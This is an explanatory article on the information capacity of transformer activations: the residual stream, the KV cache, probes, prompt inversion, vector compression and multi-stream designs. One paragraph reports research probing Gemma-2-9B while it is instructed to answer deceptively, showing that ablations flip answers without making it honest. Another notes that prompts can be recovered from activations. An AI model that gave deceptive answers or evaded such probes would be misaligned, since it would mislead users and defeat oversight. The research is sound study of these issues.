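# How much a transformer's activations can hold: the residual stream, superposition and the middle layers

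## What a transformer holds while it reads a text

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as the words of a text, by computing a vector for each item and revising those vectors over many layers. Almost all large language models are transformers. Training fixes the network's weights, so afterwards only these vectors, called activations, differ from one text to the next. They serve as the model's working memory, and anything it works out about a text before producing the next word has to fit in them. How much fits depends on the length of each vector, the precision of its numbers, the length of the text and the number of layers. It also depends on which earlier results each later computation can access.

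The original transformer had two halves, an encoder for a source sentence and a decoder for its translation. As the tutorial *The Life of a Token* (2026) explains, decoder-only models drop the encoder and use a single stack of layers to predict each token from the tokens before it. GPT-style models made this design popular, and most current language models use it.

### A short text on its way through GPT-2

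In 2020 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist ran a small test on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and described it in the post *interpreting GPT*. The test text starts "Sometimes, when people say plasma, they mean a state of matter." The second sentence starts "Other times, when people say", and the obvious next word is "plasma" again.

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. Each token selects one row of a table called the embedding matrix. In the largest GPT-2, that row is a list of 1,600 numbers, and the length of the list is called the model's width. GPT-2 also adds a vector that marks the token's position in the text. At this stage, if the same token appears twice, its two vectors differ only in the position vectors added to them, and neither contains any information about the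 surrounding words.

The vectors then pass through 48 layers, each with an attention part and an MLP part. Attention moves information between positions through several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes three shorter vectors from the activation at every position: a query, a key and a value. To update the second "say", a head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position up to and including its own, divides by the square root of the number of entries in a key, and turns the results into weights that sum to one. It then computes a weighted sum of the values, which an output matrix brings back to full width. A head that puts most of its weight on the first "plasma" can therefore copy information about that word to the second "say". Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, found heads of roughly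 this kind in small models and named them induction heads. They appeared only in models with at least two attention layers.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, typically four times the width, applies a nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original width. The entries of the longer vector are the MLP's neurons.

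After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector at the second "say" into 50,257 scores, one per token. A softmax function converts these scores, called logits, into probabilities. GPT-2 assigns the highest probability to "plasma".

### The residual stream

Neither attention nor the MLP overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it:

h(l+1) = h(l) + attention(l) + MLP(l)

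Here h(l) is the vector at one position as layer l receives it, and the MLP takes its input after the attention output is added. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write out the whole forward pass in this form in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. Additive connections of this type are older than transformers, but Elhage and colleagues named the running sum at each position the "residual stream". They describe every layer as reading from the stream through a matrix and writing to it by addition, while the stream itself does no processing. At any depth, the stream equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers.

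A layer's output therefore stays in the residual stream until another layer writes its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons may do this, since their output weights point almost opposite to their input weights. They also expected space in the stream to be scarce. Halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one. The layers above have about as many neurons, and a single vector carries all the information passing between the two groups at a given token position.

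Modern models normalise the vector before each attention and MLP part reads it. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean μ of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, and applies a learned scale γ and shift β to each entry: ((h − μ)/σ) × γ + β. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Normalisation changes only the copy that each part reads, so the stored stream keeps its size. It affects capacity because the divisor depends on everything in the stream, so a contribution of fixed size counts for less once other layers have added a lot.

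Elhage and colleagues attributed "a deeply linear structure" to the stream, and this phrase has caused some confusion. In the undated note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, the computer scientist John Hewitt asks what the stream is supposed to be linear in. It is linear in the layer outputs, since it is their sum, each with weight one. But a network without residual connections is linear in the same sense, with weight one on the last layer and zero on the rest, so the property doesn't help researchers analyse the network. When a researcher adds a vector v to the stream at some layer, v is carried forward in the sum, but every later layer also computes from a changed input. Those layers apply normalisation and the MLP's nonlinear function, and their attention may draw differently on other positions, so no simple function of v predicts the result.

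Hewitt's objection seems right for full transformers. It has less force against the models that Elhage and colleagues studied. Those models had no MLPs and the analysis left out normalisation, which makes them linear once the attention weights are held fixed. Hewitt also accepts that adding vectors often steers real models in sensible ways, perhaps because residual connections make such functions easy to learn. That is an empirical finding about trained models, and the architecture does not guarantee it.

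Several recent designs replace the plain sum of layer outputs, though Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GHC*, still call residual connections the backbone of modern language models. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, keeps four parallel streams of width 7,168 at every position and mixes them with learned weights. Each layer still reads a single mixture of width 7,168, which Li and colleagues identify as a bottleneck. In their experiments, going from four streams to eight helped little until they let separate groups of heads and neurons read separate mixtures. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes Attention Residuals, a method from the team behind the Kimi models that gives each layer a learned weighting over the outputs of earlier layers. The model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses a less resource-intensive version that first sums the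 outputs within blocks of layers. Much interpretability research has relied on GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Pythia, which all have one stream.

### The grid of positions and layers

The residual-stream vectors for one text can be arranged in a table with a column for each token and a row for each layer, plus a row for the embeddings at the bottom. For the plasma text in GPT-2, the table has about 20 columns and 49 rows, so it holds nearly a thousand vectors of 1,600 numbers each.

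The model computes the vector in row l and column t from the vectors in row l − 1, in column t and the columns to its left. Through these, the vector depends indirectly on all the lower rows in those columns. It never depends on columns to the right, because the model masks out later tokens. It also can't depend on vectors in row l or above in earlier columns. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, write the set of earlier-column states it can depend on as {(t′, l′) : t′ < t, l′ < l}. This restriction lets the model compute all positions in a row in parallel during training.

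A finished column never changes, so a model that is generating text does not need to recompute it. The model stores the keys and values from every layer and position in the key-value cache, and new positions read the earlier text only through this cache. Wang and colleagues call the stored results "depth-frozen", meaning that a result from layer 30 is available only to layers above 30 at later positions. The output of the top layer does not enter the cache. Some recent models compress the cache. *DeepSeek-V4* alternates layers that shrink the number of entries fourfold with layers that shrink it 128-fold, and keeps separate entries only for the most recent 128 tokens. At a context of one million tokens, the larger model's cache is a tenth the size of its predecessor's.

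Information from the top layers can reach the bottom layers of later columns only through the token the model writes, whose embedding enters the bottom row of the next column. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, calculate that one token carries at most log₂ of the vocabulary size in bits, about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000. Suppose the top layers at "matter" detect that the text is contrasting two senses of "plasma". The bottom layers at "Other" cannot use that result and have to derive it again from lower-level material if it is needed there. While a model reads a prompt, even the written token is unavailable as a route, because the user's text has already fixed the next token.

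### Features and the tools for finding them

A feature is a property of the text, or of the model's own state, that activations represent, such as "this word is plural" or "this passage is in French". Researchers usually look for features as directions in the stream, and measure a feature's strength by the dot product of the activation with that direction. They prefer directions to single coordinates because rotating the whole stream, together with every matrix that reads or writes it, would not change the model's behavior. If a model represents more features than the stream has dimensions, some directions must overlap, which is called superposition.

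A **probe** is a small model, often a single weighted sum, that researchers train to predict a property from activations. High accuracy shows that the activations hold information about the property in a form the probe can extract, but not whether the model uses that information. If a probe fails, that shows only that a probe of that type couldn't extract the information.

**Ablation** removes a direction or a component and lets the rest of the forward pass run. The removed part mattered if the output changes more than it does after removing a random part of the same size. If the output doesn't change, the model may still have a second copy of the information elsewhere.

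A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) is a network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It finds candidate features without anyone having to name them first. The sum only approximates the activation, and a dictionary entry that makes sense to a human reader may not be a unit the model computes with.

The **logit lens**, which nostalgebraist introduced in the GPT-2 post, applies the unembedding matrix to an activation from the middle of the network, skipping the remaining layers. At many positions it shows rough guesses in the lower layers and better ones higher up. In the plasma text, "plasma" stays far down the ranking until the very last layers, although the model must have been keeping the word somewhere to copy it. Nostalgebraist warned that the lens shows only part of what activations contain. According to the documentation for *Tuned Lens*,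 it can also give misleading results because representations may be rotated, shifted or stretched from layer to layer. The tuned lens, from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), trains a separate correcting map for each layer. A more recent method, the Jacobian lens, uses an activation's average effect on the words the model produces.

### Decodable information and used information

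Many claims about what a model "represents" rest on probes alone, which show that information can be decoded but not that the model uses it. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, studied this difference in two-layer models that predict closing brackets. In the harder versions of the task, a probe's estimate of nesting depth correlated with the true depth at 0.67, yet removing the depth direction did not lower accuracy. Masking the attention link from a closing bracket to its opening partner lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with about one point for a random link. Further interventions suggested that the models do use the depth direction to help determine where attention goes.

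The same gap appears in a much larger model. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, when it was instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked the 16,384 directions of an SAE in two ways, by how heavily the probe weighted them and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two top-16 lists had two directions in common. Ablating directions that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 to 27 percent of answers, depending on how many were removed. Ablating directions that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped 6 percent, and ablating random ones flipped 1 percent. The SAE missed roughly a fifth of the activation (its normalised squared error was 0.21), so the test could not detect any part of the mechanism in that remainder. The ablation also did not make the model honest,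 since 86 of the 90 flips in one set went from "True" to "False".

Sometimes a model's activations contain the right answer while its output is wrong. On trials where a model had chosen wrongly among about 50 candidates, *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe on the last layer still recovered the correct one 74 percent of the time, against about 2 percent by chance. One explanation is that a probe can use any direction in the activations, while the model's choice between two words depends only on the difference between their rows of the unembedding matrix. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) makes this point about Pythia-6.9B, whose activations encoded whether a subject was singular or plural before its output reflected it. But such results do not prove that the information was lost on the way to the output. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*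 (2026) gives the counterexample of a model that always picks option zero, although the score it assigns to the other option determines the right answer exactly. A probe is right every time this model is wrong, but everything the probe finds is also in the model's output scores.

Activations can also affect a model's answer when probes recover little from them. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that probes recovered little about the count from some middle-layer activations, but replacing those activations with ones from another image changed the model's answer.

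### Three meanings of capacity

"How much can the activations hold?" is really three questions, and the answers can differ enormously.

One measure of how much a transformer's activations can hold is nominal capacity, the number of bits the stored numbers could take up, whatever they represent. A GPT-2 vector of 1,600 numbers at 16 bits each has a nominal capacity of 25,600 bits.

Another measure is how much the activations reveal about the text, which information theory calls mutual information. Because the model computes its activations from the text, they cannot reveal more about it than the text contains, and no later layer can add to the total. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) notes that the vectors the language model BERT computes for a sentence provably contain the same information about any task as the sentence itself. The measure is therefore less helpful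 than it sounds, because it shows no gain from the network's processing.

What the work does change is how much a later layer can extract, and this is the accessible information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define it relative to a family V of allowed predictors:

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z)

H_V(Y) is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V can reach on Y without the activation Z, and H_V(Y | Z) is the lowest with Z. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) uses encryption to show how usable information differs from mutual information. An encrypted text contains as much information as the original, but a reader who cannot decrypt the text can use none of that information. Computation can therefore increase usable information, and *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal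 Representations During Training* (2020) describes later layers of a network as making the same information easier to extract.

In the plasma example, the 20 embeddings in the bottom row already determine the answer as fully as anything above them will. But the unembedding matrix, applied to the vector at the second "say", can't extract the answer until the layers have moved and reshaped the relevant information. Any estimate of accessible information therefore depends on the method used to extract it. A linear probe will miss information encoded in a strongly nonlinear form, as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out, though an MLP in the next layer might still decode it. A large nonlinear probe may overestimate what is accessible, because it may extract information that no single layer of the model could.

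## How many bits the activations can store

### The count for Llama-3.1-8B

Llama-3.1-8B is a language model with 8 billion weights that Meta released in 2024. It is convenient for this count because its configuration is public and its design is close to the standard transformer. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and 8 key-value heads per layer. A configuration table in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) gives the same values, along with the other figures needed, which are 128 entries per head, numbers in the 16-bit format bfloat16, and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. Each layer has 32 attention heads, but groups of four share one set of keys and values, which keeps the cache small.

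One residual-stream vector therefore takes 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits, or 8 KiB. For the key-value cache, each token needs a key and a value for 8 heads of 128 entries in all 32 layers:

2 × 8 × 128 × 32 × 16 bits = 1,048,576 bits = 128 KiB

At 8,192 tokens the cache takes up 1 GiB. At the model's maximum of 131,072 tokens it takes up 16 GiB.

| Stored for one token | Numbers | Bits |
|---|---|---|
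| The token itself | one of 128,256 | about 17 |
| Key and value entries at one layer | 2,048 | 32,768 |
| One residual-stream vector | 4,096 | 65,536 |
| Key-value cache, all layers | 65,536 | 1,048,576 |
| All 33 residual-stream vectors | 135,168 | 2,162,688 |

The keys and values at one layer together contain half as many numbers as the residual vector they come from. A later position therefore can't generally recover the whole layer-12 vector from that layer's keys and values, although it may get some of the missing information from other layers.

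A token carries at most log₂ 128,256 bits, or about 17, so the cache is about 60,000 times larger than the text it was computed from. An 8,192-token text comes to about 139,000 bits, which three residual vectors could in principle store.

The cache is about 60,000 times larger than the text, but it adds no information, since anyone who has the text and the weights can recompute all of it. A gigabyte of memory can be in any of 2^8,589,934,592 states, but 8,192-token texts can produce at most about 2^139,000 of them. The rest of the space stores results computed from the text, in the form that each layer's attention heads need.

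### Whether the whole text survives

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a decoder-only transformer is injective for practically all settings of its weights, meaning that any two different prompts give different final-layer vectors at the last position. This needed proof because attention averages over many positions and normalisation discards the size of a vector. Two different prompts could in principle have ended up with the same activations, which would then hold less information than the text.

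The proof treats the squared distance between the two final vectors as a function of the model's weights. If the components are smooth enough, this function is real-analytic, which means that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw misses with probability one. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one setting of the weights where the two vectors differ, so the function is not zero everywhere, and random initialisation gives the two prompts different final vectors with probability one. This remains true after any finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1, because a step cannot collapse a region of weight space that has volume onto a set of measure zero.

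This result applies to exact real numbers, and it can't hold for every prompt when numbers are stored in 16 bits. One vector in Llama-3.1-8B can take at most 2^65,536 values. Once prompts are longer than 3,862 tokens, there are more possible prompts than values, so some prompts must share a final vector. Nikolaou and colleagues list quantisation (rounding numbers to fewer bits) as one way to produce collisions on purpose.

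In practice, two different prompts are unlikely to produce the same vector. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-position vectors of 100,000 prompts from web text, Wikipedia and code, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two identical in any model or layer they tested. They also took the ten prompts whose vectors were closest together and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model for GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, again with no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two prompts' vectors was 0.001 in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle layer and 0.620 in the last.

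The same team wrote an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the prompt from the vectors at one layer. Since a vector depends only on its own token and the tokens before it, SIPIT tries candidate tokens at the first position until one reproduces the observed vector, then moves on to the next position. It recovered all 100 twenty-token prompts from GPT-2 Small. It also recovered all 50 ten-token prompts from a version of Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits, trying an average of 0.21 percent of the vocabulary at each position.

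In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) searched for each token with a continuous vector and chose an actual token only at the end. They recovered 66.9 percent of ten-token prompts exactly from the last layer of GPT-2 Small with their standard settings, and 97.5 percent with twice as many search steps and five times as many candidate tokens. The errors fell mostly on very common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma, whose embeddings lie close together. SIPIT made no errors on a set of 100 such prompts, so the failures came from the search method, not from missing information.

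These results matter for privacy, since anyone who obtains the activations and the weights can usually recover the user's text. They are much weaker evidence of how much information the model itself can use. SIPIT has the vectors at every position, so it only has to recover one more token, about 17 bits, from each. Recovering a long prompt from the last vector alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work. An algorithm with the exact weights can also use a difference of 0.001 between two vectors, which the model's next layer may not be able to do.

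### How much a model can extract from one vector

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, came closer to measuring accessible information. They froze a language model and put one trainable vector in front of a text, where a token's embedding would go. Then they adjusted the vector by gradient descent until the model could predict the text from it. They trained a separate vector for each text.

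A text counted as recovered if the model predicted more than 99 percent of its tokens, with the correct earlier tokens supplied at each step. Llama-3.1-8B reached 1,568 tokens, both on old books and on fan fiction published online after the model's release. The next length tested was 2,048, so the true limit lies between the two. On random words the model reached 792 tokens.

The gap between books and random words nearly disappears when it is measured in bits. Kuratov and colleagues define information gain as the drop in the model's total log loss on a text when the model is given the trained vector. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gain was about 4,900 bits on books and 4,500 on random words. The model reproduced a text perfectly if its total loss without the vector was below this amount. For longer or harder texts, the vector removed a roughly constant amount of loss. So the limit is on bits, and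 a vector can store more book text than random words because the model can already predict much of the book text.

| Model | Width | Longest book text (tokens) | Information gain (bits) | Gain per stored number (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 160 | 793 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 512 | 2,120 | 1.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3,072 | 1,024 | 3,292 | 1.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,568 | 4,866 | 1.19 |

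In the Llama models, each 16-bit number contributes about one usable bit, roughly 7 percent of its nominal capacity. Kuratov and colleagues report a higher share because they count in tokens. With the vector, Llama-3.1-8B got 1,094 more tokens right, which is 28 percent of the theoretical maximum of about 3,860. The bit figure seems the better guide, because the token count treats every added token as worth 17 bits, although the model could usually have narrowed down the choice without the vector.

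They also write that the 3B and 8B Llama models have the same theoretical capacity and that the 8B model uses much more of it. That looks like a mistake, since the configuration table gives the 3B model a width of 3,072. With the correct widths, the three Llama models use nearly equal shares of their theoretical capacity. The outlier is Pythia-1.4B, which recovers less than half as much information as Llama-3.2-1B from vectors of the same width. Training clearly matters as well as width.

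More vectors store more text, though not quite in proportion. Llama-3.2-1B recovered 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors, or 448 per vector, compared with 512 from a single vector.

The experiment shows that the layers above a vector can use several thousand bits from it if those bits are stored in the right form. It doesn't show that an ordinary activation holds 1,568 tokens. An ordinary input vector is one of 128,256 rows in the embedding table and identifies one token. The crammed vectors came from a long search that used the correct answer, not from a forward pass. According to Kuratov and colleagues, methods that train a network to compress text into vectors achieve a lossless ratio of only about 10 to 1. The model also applied all its layers to the crammed vector again for each new token and could use the earlier tokens to track its place in the text, so it had much more help reading the vector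 than a single layer in the middle of a forward pass has.

### How many outputs a model can reach

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, derived a limit of this kind from numerical precision. Suppose that every entry of an input vector lies within a distance r of zero, and that the model can't distinguish values less than ε apart. Each entry then has about 1 + 2r/ε distinguishable settings, so m vectors of width d allow at most

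(1 + 2r/ε)^(d × m)

different inputs. If the model always picks the most probable next token, each input leads to one output, and the same number limits the outputs. A vocabulary of V tokens allows V^n sequences of length n. Some sequences must therefore be out of reach as soon as

n > m × d × ln(1 + 2r/ε) / ln V

Beyond this length, each additional token divides the bound on the reachable share by V, which is 128,256 in Llama-3.1-8B.

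Meyer and colleagues tested the prediction by compressing texts into one to five vectors. Their criterion was stricter than Kuratov's, because the model had to generate the whole text by itself without an error. The success rate stayed high up to a certain text length and then fell steeply. That length grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of vectors. For Pythia-1B, their slides show it growing by about 137 tokens with each extra vector.

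The theoretical limit was 8 to 20 times higher than the measured one, depending on the model. Part of the gap arises because real activations don't fill the available space evenly and common tokens take up larger regions of it than rare ones. Correcting for both reduced the factor to between 4.6 and 10.8. The abstract gives it as less than 10, but the values for Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B are slightly higher. So the formula is right about the proportionality but remains a loose upper bound. It can't show whether the remaining gap comes from wasted space, weak readout or an optimiser that failed to find the best vector.

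For ordinary prompts, the prompt's length limits the number of possible outputs more tightly than numerical precision does. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^m possible prompts of m tokens, so greedy decoding can produce at most V^m different outputs from them, however precise the arithmetic.

A second theorem in the same paper states that a transformer can generate only finitely many sequences in total, even if prompts can be any length. It needs a stronger assumption, that the model can't distinguish two prompts whose vectors have nearly the same overall distribution. Meyer and colleagues draw a doubtful connection between this theorem and a familiar failure, in which models trained to copy strings of up to 50 tokens copy well for a while and then abruptly stop working on longer strings. The length limit in the theorem grows exponentially with width and already exceeds 10^300 tokens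 at a width of 1,000. When copying breaks down within the model's context window, the cause probably has more to do with what the model learned from short strings.

### What takes up the room

Space in the residual stream also fills up during the forward pass, because old material stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The stream's norm therefore tends to grow. In *Residual Stream Norms Grow Exponentially over the Forward Pass*, Heimersheim and Turner (2023) measured growth of about 4.5 percent per layer in GPT-2 XL, which compounds to a factor of about eight over 48 layers. After normalisation, anything written at the first layer and never reinforced has roughly an eighth of its original strength by the last layer. They suspect that the norm grows because outweighing old material with larger new outputs is easier than deleting it.

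The residual stream can also lose precision as its entries grow. Bfloat16 keeps eight significant binary digits, so neighbouring values are 1/128 apart between 1 and 2, but 4 apart between 512 and 1,024. If the stream is stored in this format, adding 1 to an entry of 800 leaves it at 800.

Some components delete what earlier ones wrote. Elhage and colleagues saw only hints of this in the weights, but Dao, Lau and colleagues later found a clear case in a four-layer model, where several attention heads consistently removed what an earlier head had written (*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, 2023). Deletion frees a direction for reuse, but it uses up part of a layer's output. It also complicates interpretation, because a researcher who looks only at the earlier head's output will credit it with an effect that later heads have cancelled.

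A few entries are enormous and carry almost no information about the text. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found single entries up to 100,000 times larger than typical ones, at fixed coordinates and at only a few positions, such as the first token. Their values barely change from one text to another. Setting these entries to zero broke the model, but setting them to their average values changed almost nothing. They seem to work as constants that many attention heads rely on. They occupy few coordinates, so they directly take up little room. But normalisation shrinks everything else at those positions to nearly nothing, so those positions are probably poor places to store other information.

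### Widening the stream without widening the layers

If a model is limited by how much its residual stream can hold, widening the stream should improve performance. But every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream has to grow too, so any improvement could come from the extra weights. Mak and Flanigan (2025) calculate in *Residual Matrix Transformers* that doubling only the stream's width in a model with the dimensions of GPT-2 Medium doubles the number of weights and raises the computation by about 94 percent.

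Their design avoids this by replacing each residual vector with a matrix. To store a vector x, a layer multiplies it by a learned key vector q and adds the resulting matrix q xᵀ to the stream. To retrieve x, a later layer multiplies the stream by a matching key, which returns x plus interference from everything else in the matrix. Longer keys make the stream larger, but the vectors that the attention heads and MLPs process stay the same size. Doubling the size of the stream adds less than 1 percent to both the number of weights and the amount of computation.

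The main comparison is between a 405-million-weight transformer and a matrix model with 305 million weights and a residual stream four times as large. The matrix model reached the same training loss with 58 percent less computation and 41 percent fewer training tokens, but took 4 percent longer to train because its code was not optimised for the hardware. The two models differ in several ways at once, including their attention weights.

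In a second experiment, Mak and Flanigan trained six versions of a model the size of GPT-2 Small that differed only in stream size, from 384 to 4,096 numbers. The loss fell with each increase in stream size. The largest version reached the same loss as the one with GPT-2's usual 768 numbers, using 23 percent less computation and 25 percent fewer tokens. At 768 numbers, the matrix model and an ordinary transformer ended at almost the same loss, 3.42 and 3.43, so the matrix design gave hardly any benefit until the stream was larger. These are small models, though, and no one has shown that the saving is the same at the scale of current systems.

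Hyper-connections, which date from 2024, take a different route and have reached much larger models. They keep n parallel streams at each position, usually four, as in DeepSeek-V4. If the rows of a matrix X are the streams, a layer F updates them as

X(l+1) = A X(l) + w F(r X(l))

Here, r combines the streams into one vector of normal width for the layer to read, w sets how strongly the layer's output goes into each stream, and A mixes the streams with one another. The model learns all three and can adjust them to the text.

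The mixing causes problems in deep networks because the effect of A multiplies from layer to layer. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a 27-billion-weight model, the combined mixing could amplify a signal about 3,000 times, and training became unstable around step 12,000. The paper's method, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), forces the entries of A to be non-negative and every row and column to sum to one. This kept the largest amplification at about 1.6. With four streams, mHC raised the model's score from 59.0 to 63.4 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 43.8 to 51.0 on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. Training took 6.7 percent longer.

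### What the extra streams do

A lower loss does not show that the streams store more. Xie and colleagues tested the three parts of hyper-connections by adding them one at a time. The learned mixing A alone reduced the loss by 0.022. Adding learned reading weights brought the total reduction to 0.025, and adding learned writing weights brought it to 0.027.

So most of the gain came from a setup in which every layer read the plain average of the streams and wrote the same output to all of them. In that setup, mixing can help only by changing how much each earlier output counts in the average. The model might be storing an early result in one stream and retrieving it later, which would make use of the extra storage. Or it might be reducing the weight of older outputs, which a single stream with a learned decay rate could also do. The mHC results are some evidence against simple decay. Its mixing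 step leaves the average of the streams unchanged, so it can't fade old content out of all of them at once, but mHC still beat unconstrained hyper-connections on seven of eight benchmarks.

Sixteen streams are only slightly better than four, which also suggests that storage is not all that matters. *xHC* (2026), a technical report from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the company Xiaohongshu and others, tested this with mHC on a 2.5-billion-weight model. The loss fell by only 0.006, while training took 32 percent more computation. According to the report, this is because a layer writes only one vector. It can add different amounts of that vector to different streams, but all sixteen then hold weighted sums of the same few dozen outputs, and many of those sums are redundant.

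xHC gives each layer more to write by computing three extra vectors after each MLP. These combine the MLP's outputs at the current and preceding positions, over spans of 4, 8 and 12 tokens. To limit the overhead, xHC updates only 4 of the 16 streams at a time, but every layer can still read all of them. In an 18-billion-weight model, the average score over twelve benchmarks was 40.6 with one stream, 44.8 with mHC and 48.8 with xHC. To reach the same loss as xHC, the single-stream design needed 1.50 times as much computation and mHC needed 1.19 times as much.

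An ablation on a 10-billion-weight model shows where the improvement came from:

| Design | Streams | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residual stream | 1 | 2.029 |
| mHC | 4 | 2.004 |
| mHC | 16 | 1.998 |
| mHC with the extra vectors | 16 | 1.984 |
| xHC | 16 | 1.983 |

Twelve more streams lowered the loss by 0.006, and the extra vectors lowered it by another 0.014. These vectors fill up the streams, but they also give the model a new way to move information between neighbouring positions, which could help even with a single stream. They helped more as the number of streams rose from 4 to 8 to 16, which fits the report's explanation. However, the report doesn't include a comparison with an ordinary single-stream model that has the same extra vectors.

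### More room or easier training

All these designs also change how signals and gradients pass through the network, so some of the gain may come from easier training. Mak and Flanigan count this among their model's advantages. They calculate that most of its reading and writing operations keep the variance of signals closer to constant at the start of training than the operations they replace. The near-tie at equal stream size suggests that this effect is small by itself. But the variance also depends on the length of the keys, so enlarging the stream changes the starting conditions too, and the experiment can't fully separate the effect of a larger stream from that of easier training.

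The xHC report partly checked this by repeating the 18-billion-weight experiment with Muon, an optimiser that makes the weight updates more even across directions. The single-stream model's score improved from 40.6 to 43.1, and xHC raised it further to 49.9. The gain from xHC shrank from 8.2 points under AdamW, the usual optimiser, to 6.8 points under Muon. Part of the original gain may have come from making up for a weakness of AdamW, but most of it remained. But a different optimiser doesn't remove every training difficulty that extra streams might ease.

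The clearest evidence that a residual stream can run out of room comes from image models. In *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers*, Liang, Kou and colleagues (2026) studied models that generate pictures by removing noise. Such a model can learn to predict either the clean image or the "velocity", which is the clean image minus the noise. The two are mathematically interchangeable, but predicting velocity requires the model to carry the noise through all its layers to the output. For patches of 16 × 16 pixels, it takes 8 of 768 directions to account for 90 percent of the variation in clean images and 668 to account for the same share in velocity.

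A plain model had an FID of 10.19 when it predicted clean images and 139.83 when it predicted velocity. FID compares generated images with real ones, and lower is better. Liang and colleagues then used hyper-connections to make the stream four times as large, with almost no change in computation, and report that velocity prediction, which had failed completely, now worked. The original width was also enough when a single learned number was used to pass the noisy input around the layers to the output, which brought the FID to 9.99.

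Noise is an extreme case because it can't be compressed and every bit of it has to reach the output. A language model receives about 17 bits per position and has 65,536 bits to store them in. If its residual stream is crowded, the crowding would have to come from the results that the layers compute and the form in which later layers need them, rather than from the input.

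## What depth adds that width and extra tokens do not

A wider residual stream can hold more results at each layer, but it doesn't let the model perform more steps in sequence. A step that needs another step's result has to happen in a later layer, so the number of layers limits how long a chain of such steps can be.

### Many routes, all of limited length

People have argued online about whether a longer context lets a model "think longer" before it answers. Some say it does, because each new position can read results from all earlier positions, so a longer text gives the model more earlier work to build on. Others object that the model has the same number of layers however long the text is.

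The first view is about the number of routes that information can take through the grid of positions and layers. Suppose that a layer stores something in the key-value cache, and that attention reads it m positions further right and n layers higher, perhaps after several stops on the way. The information has to move right m times and up n times, in any order, so the number of possible routes is

C(m + n, n) = (m + n)! / (m! × n!)

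For the 20-token plasma text in GPT-2, about 17 quadrillion routes lead from the first position at the first layer to the last position at the top layer (m = 19, n = 47). Doubling the text to 40 tokens multiplies that number by about 265 million.

The objection is that extra tokens do not lengthen the longest route information can take through the model. Every processing step moves information up a layer, so no route through GPT-2 passes through more than 48 layers, whether the text has 20 tokens or a thousand. Moving information to a later token does not lengthen the route, because attention can cross any distance within one layer.

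A longer text lets the model compute more results side by side and combine them in more ways, but it doesn't allow longer chains of steps. Suppose a user asks for 84 × 53 and then explains how to format the answer. The model may work out the product at the positions of the formatting instructions, although the next few words don't depend on it. Later positions can use that result, but if layer 20 finishes the product, they can read it only from layer 21 up, so starting early saves no layers.

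### Layers as rounds of messages

The limit on route length matters because some tasks need long chains. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) proved this in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* by constructing, for any fixed number of layers L, a task that becomes far easier with one more layer.

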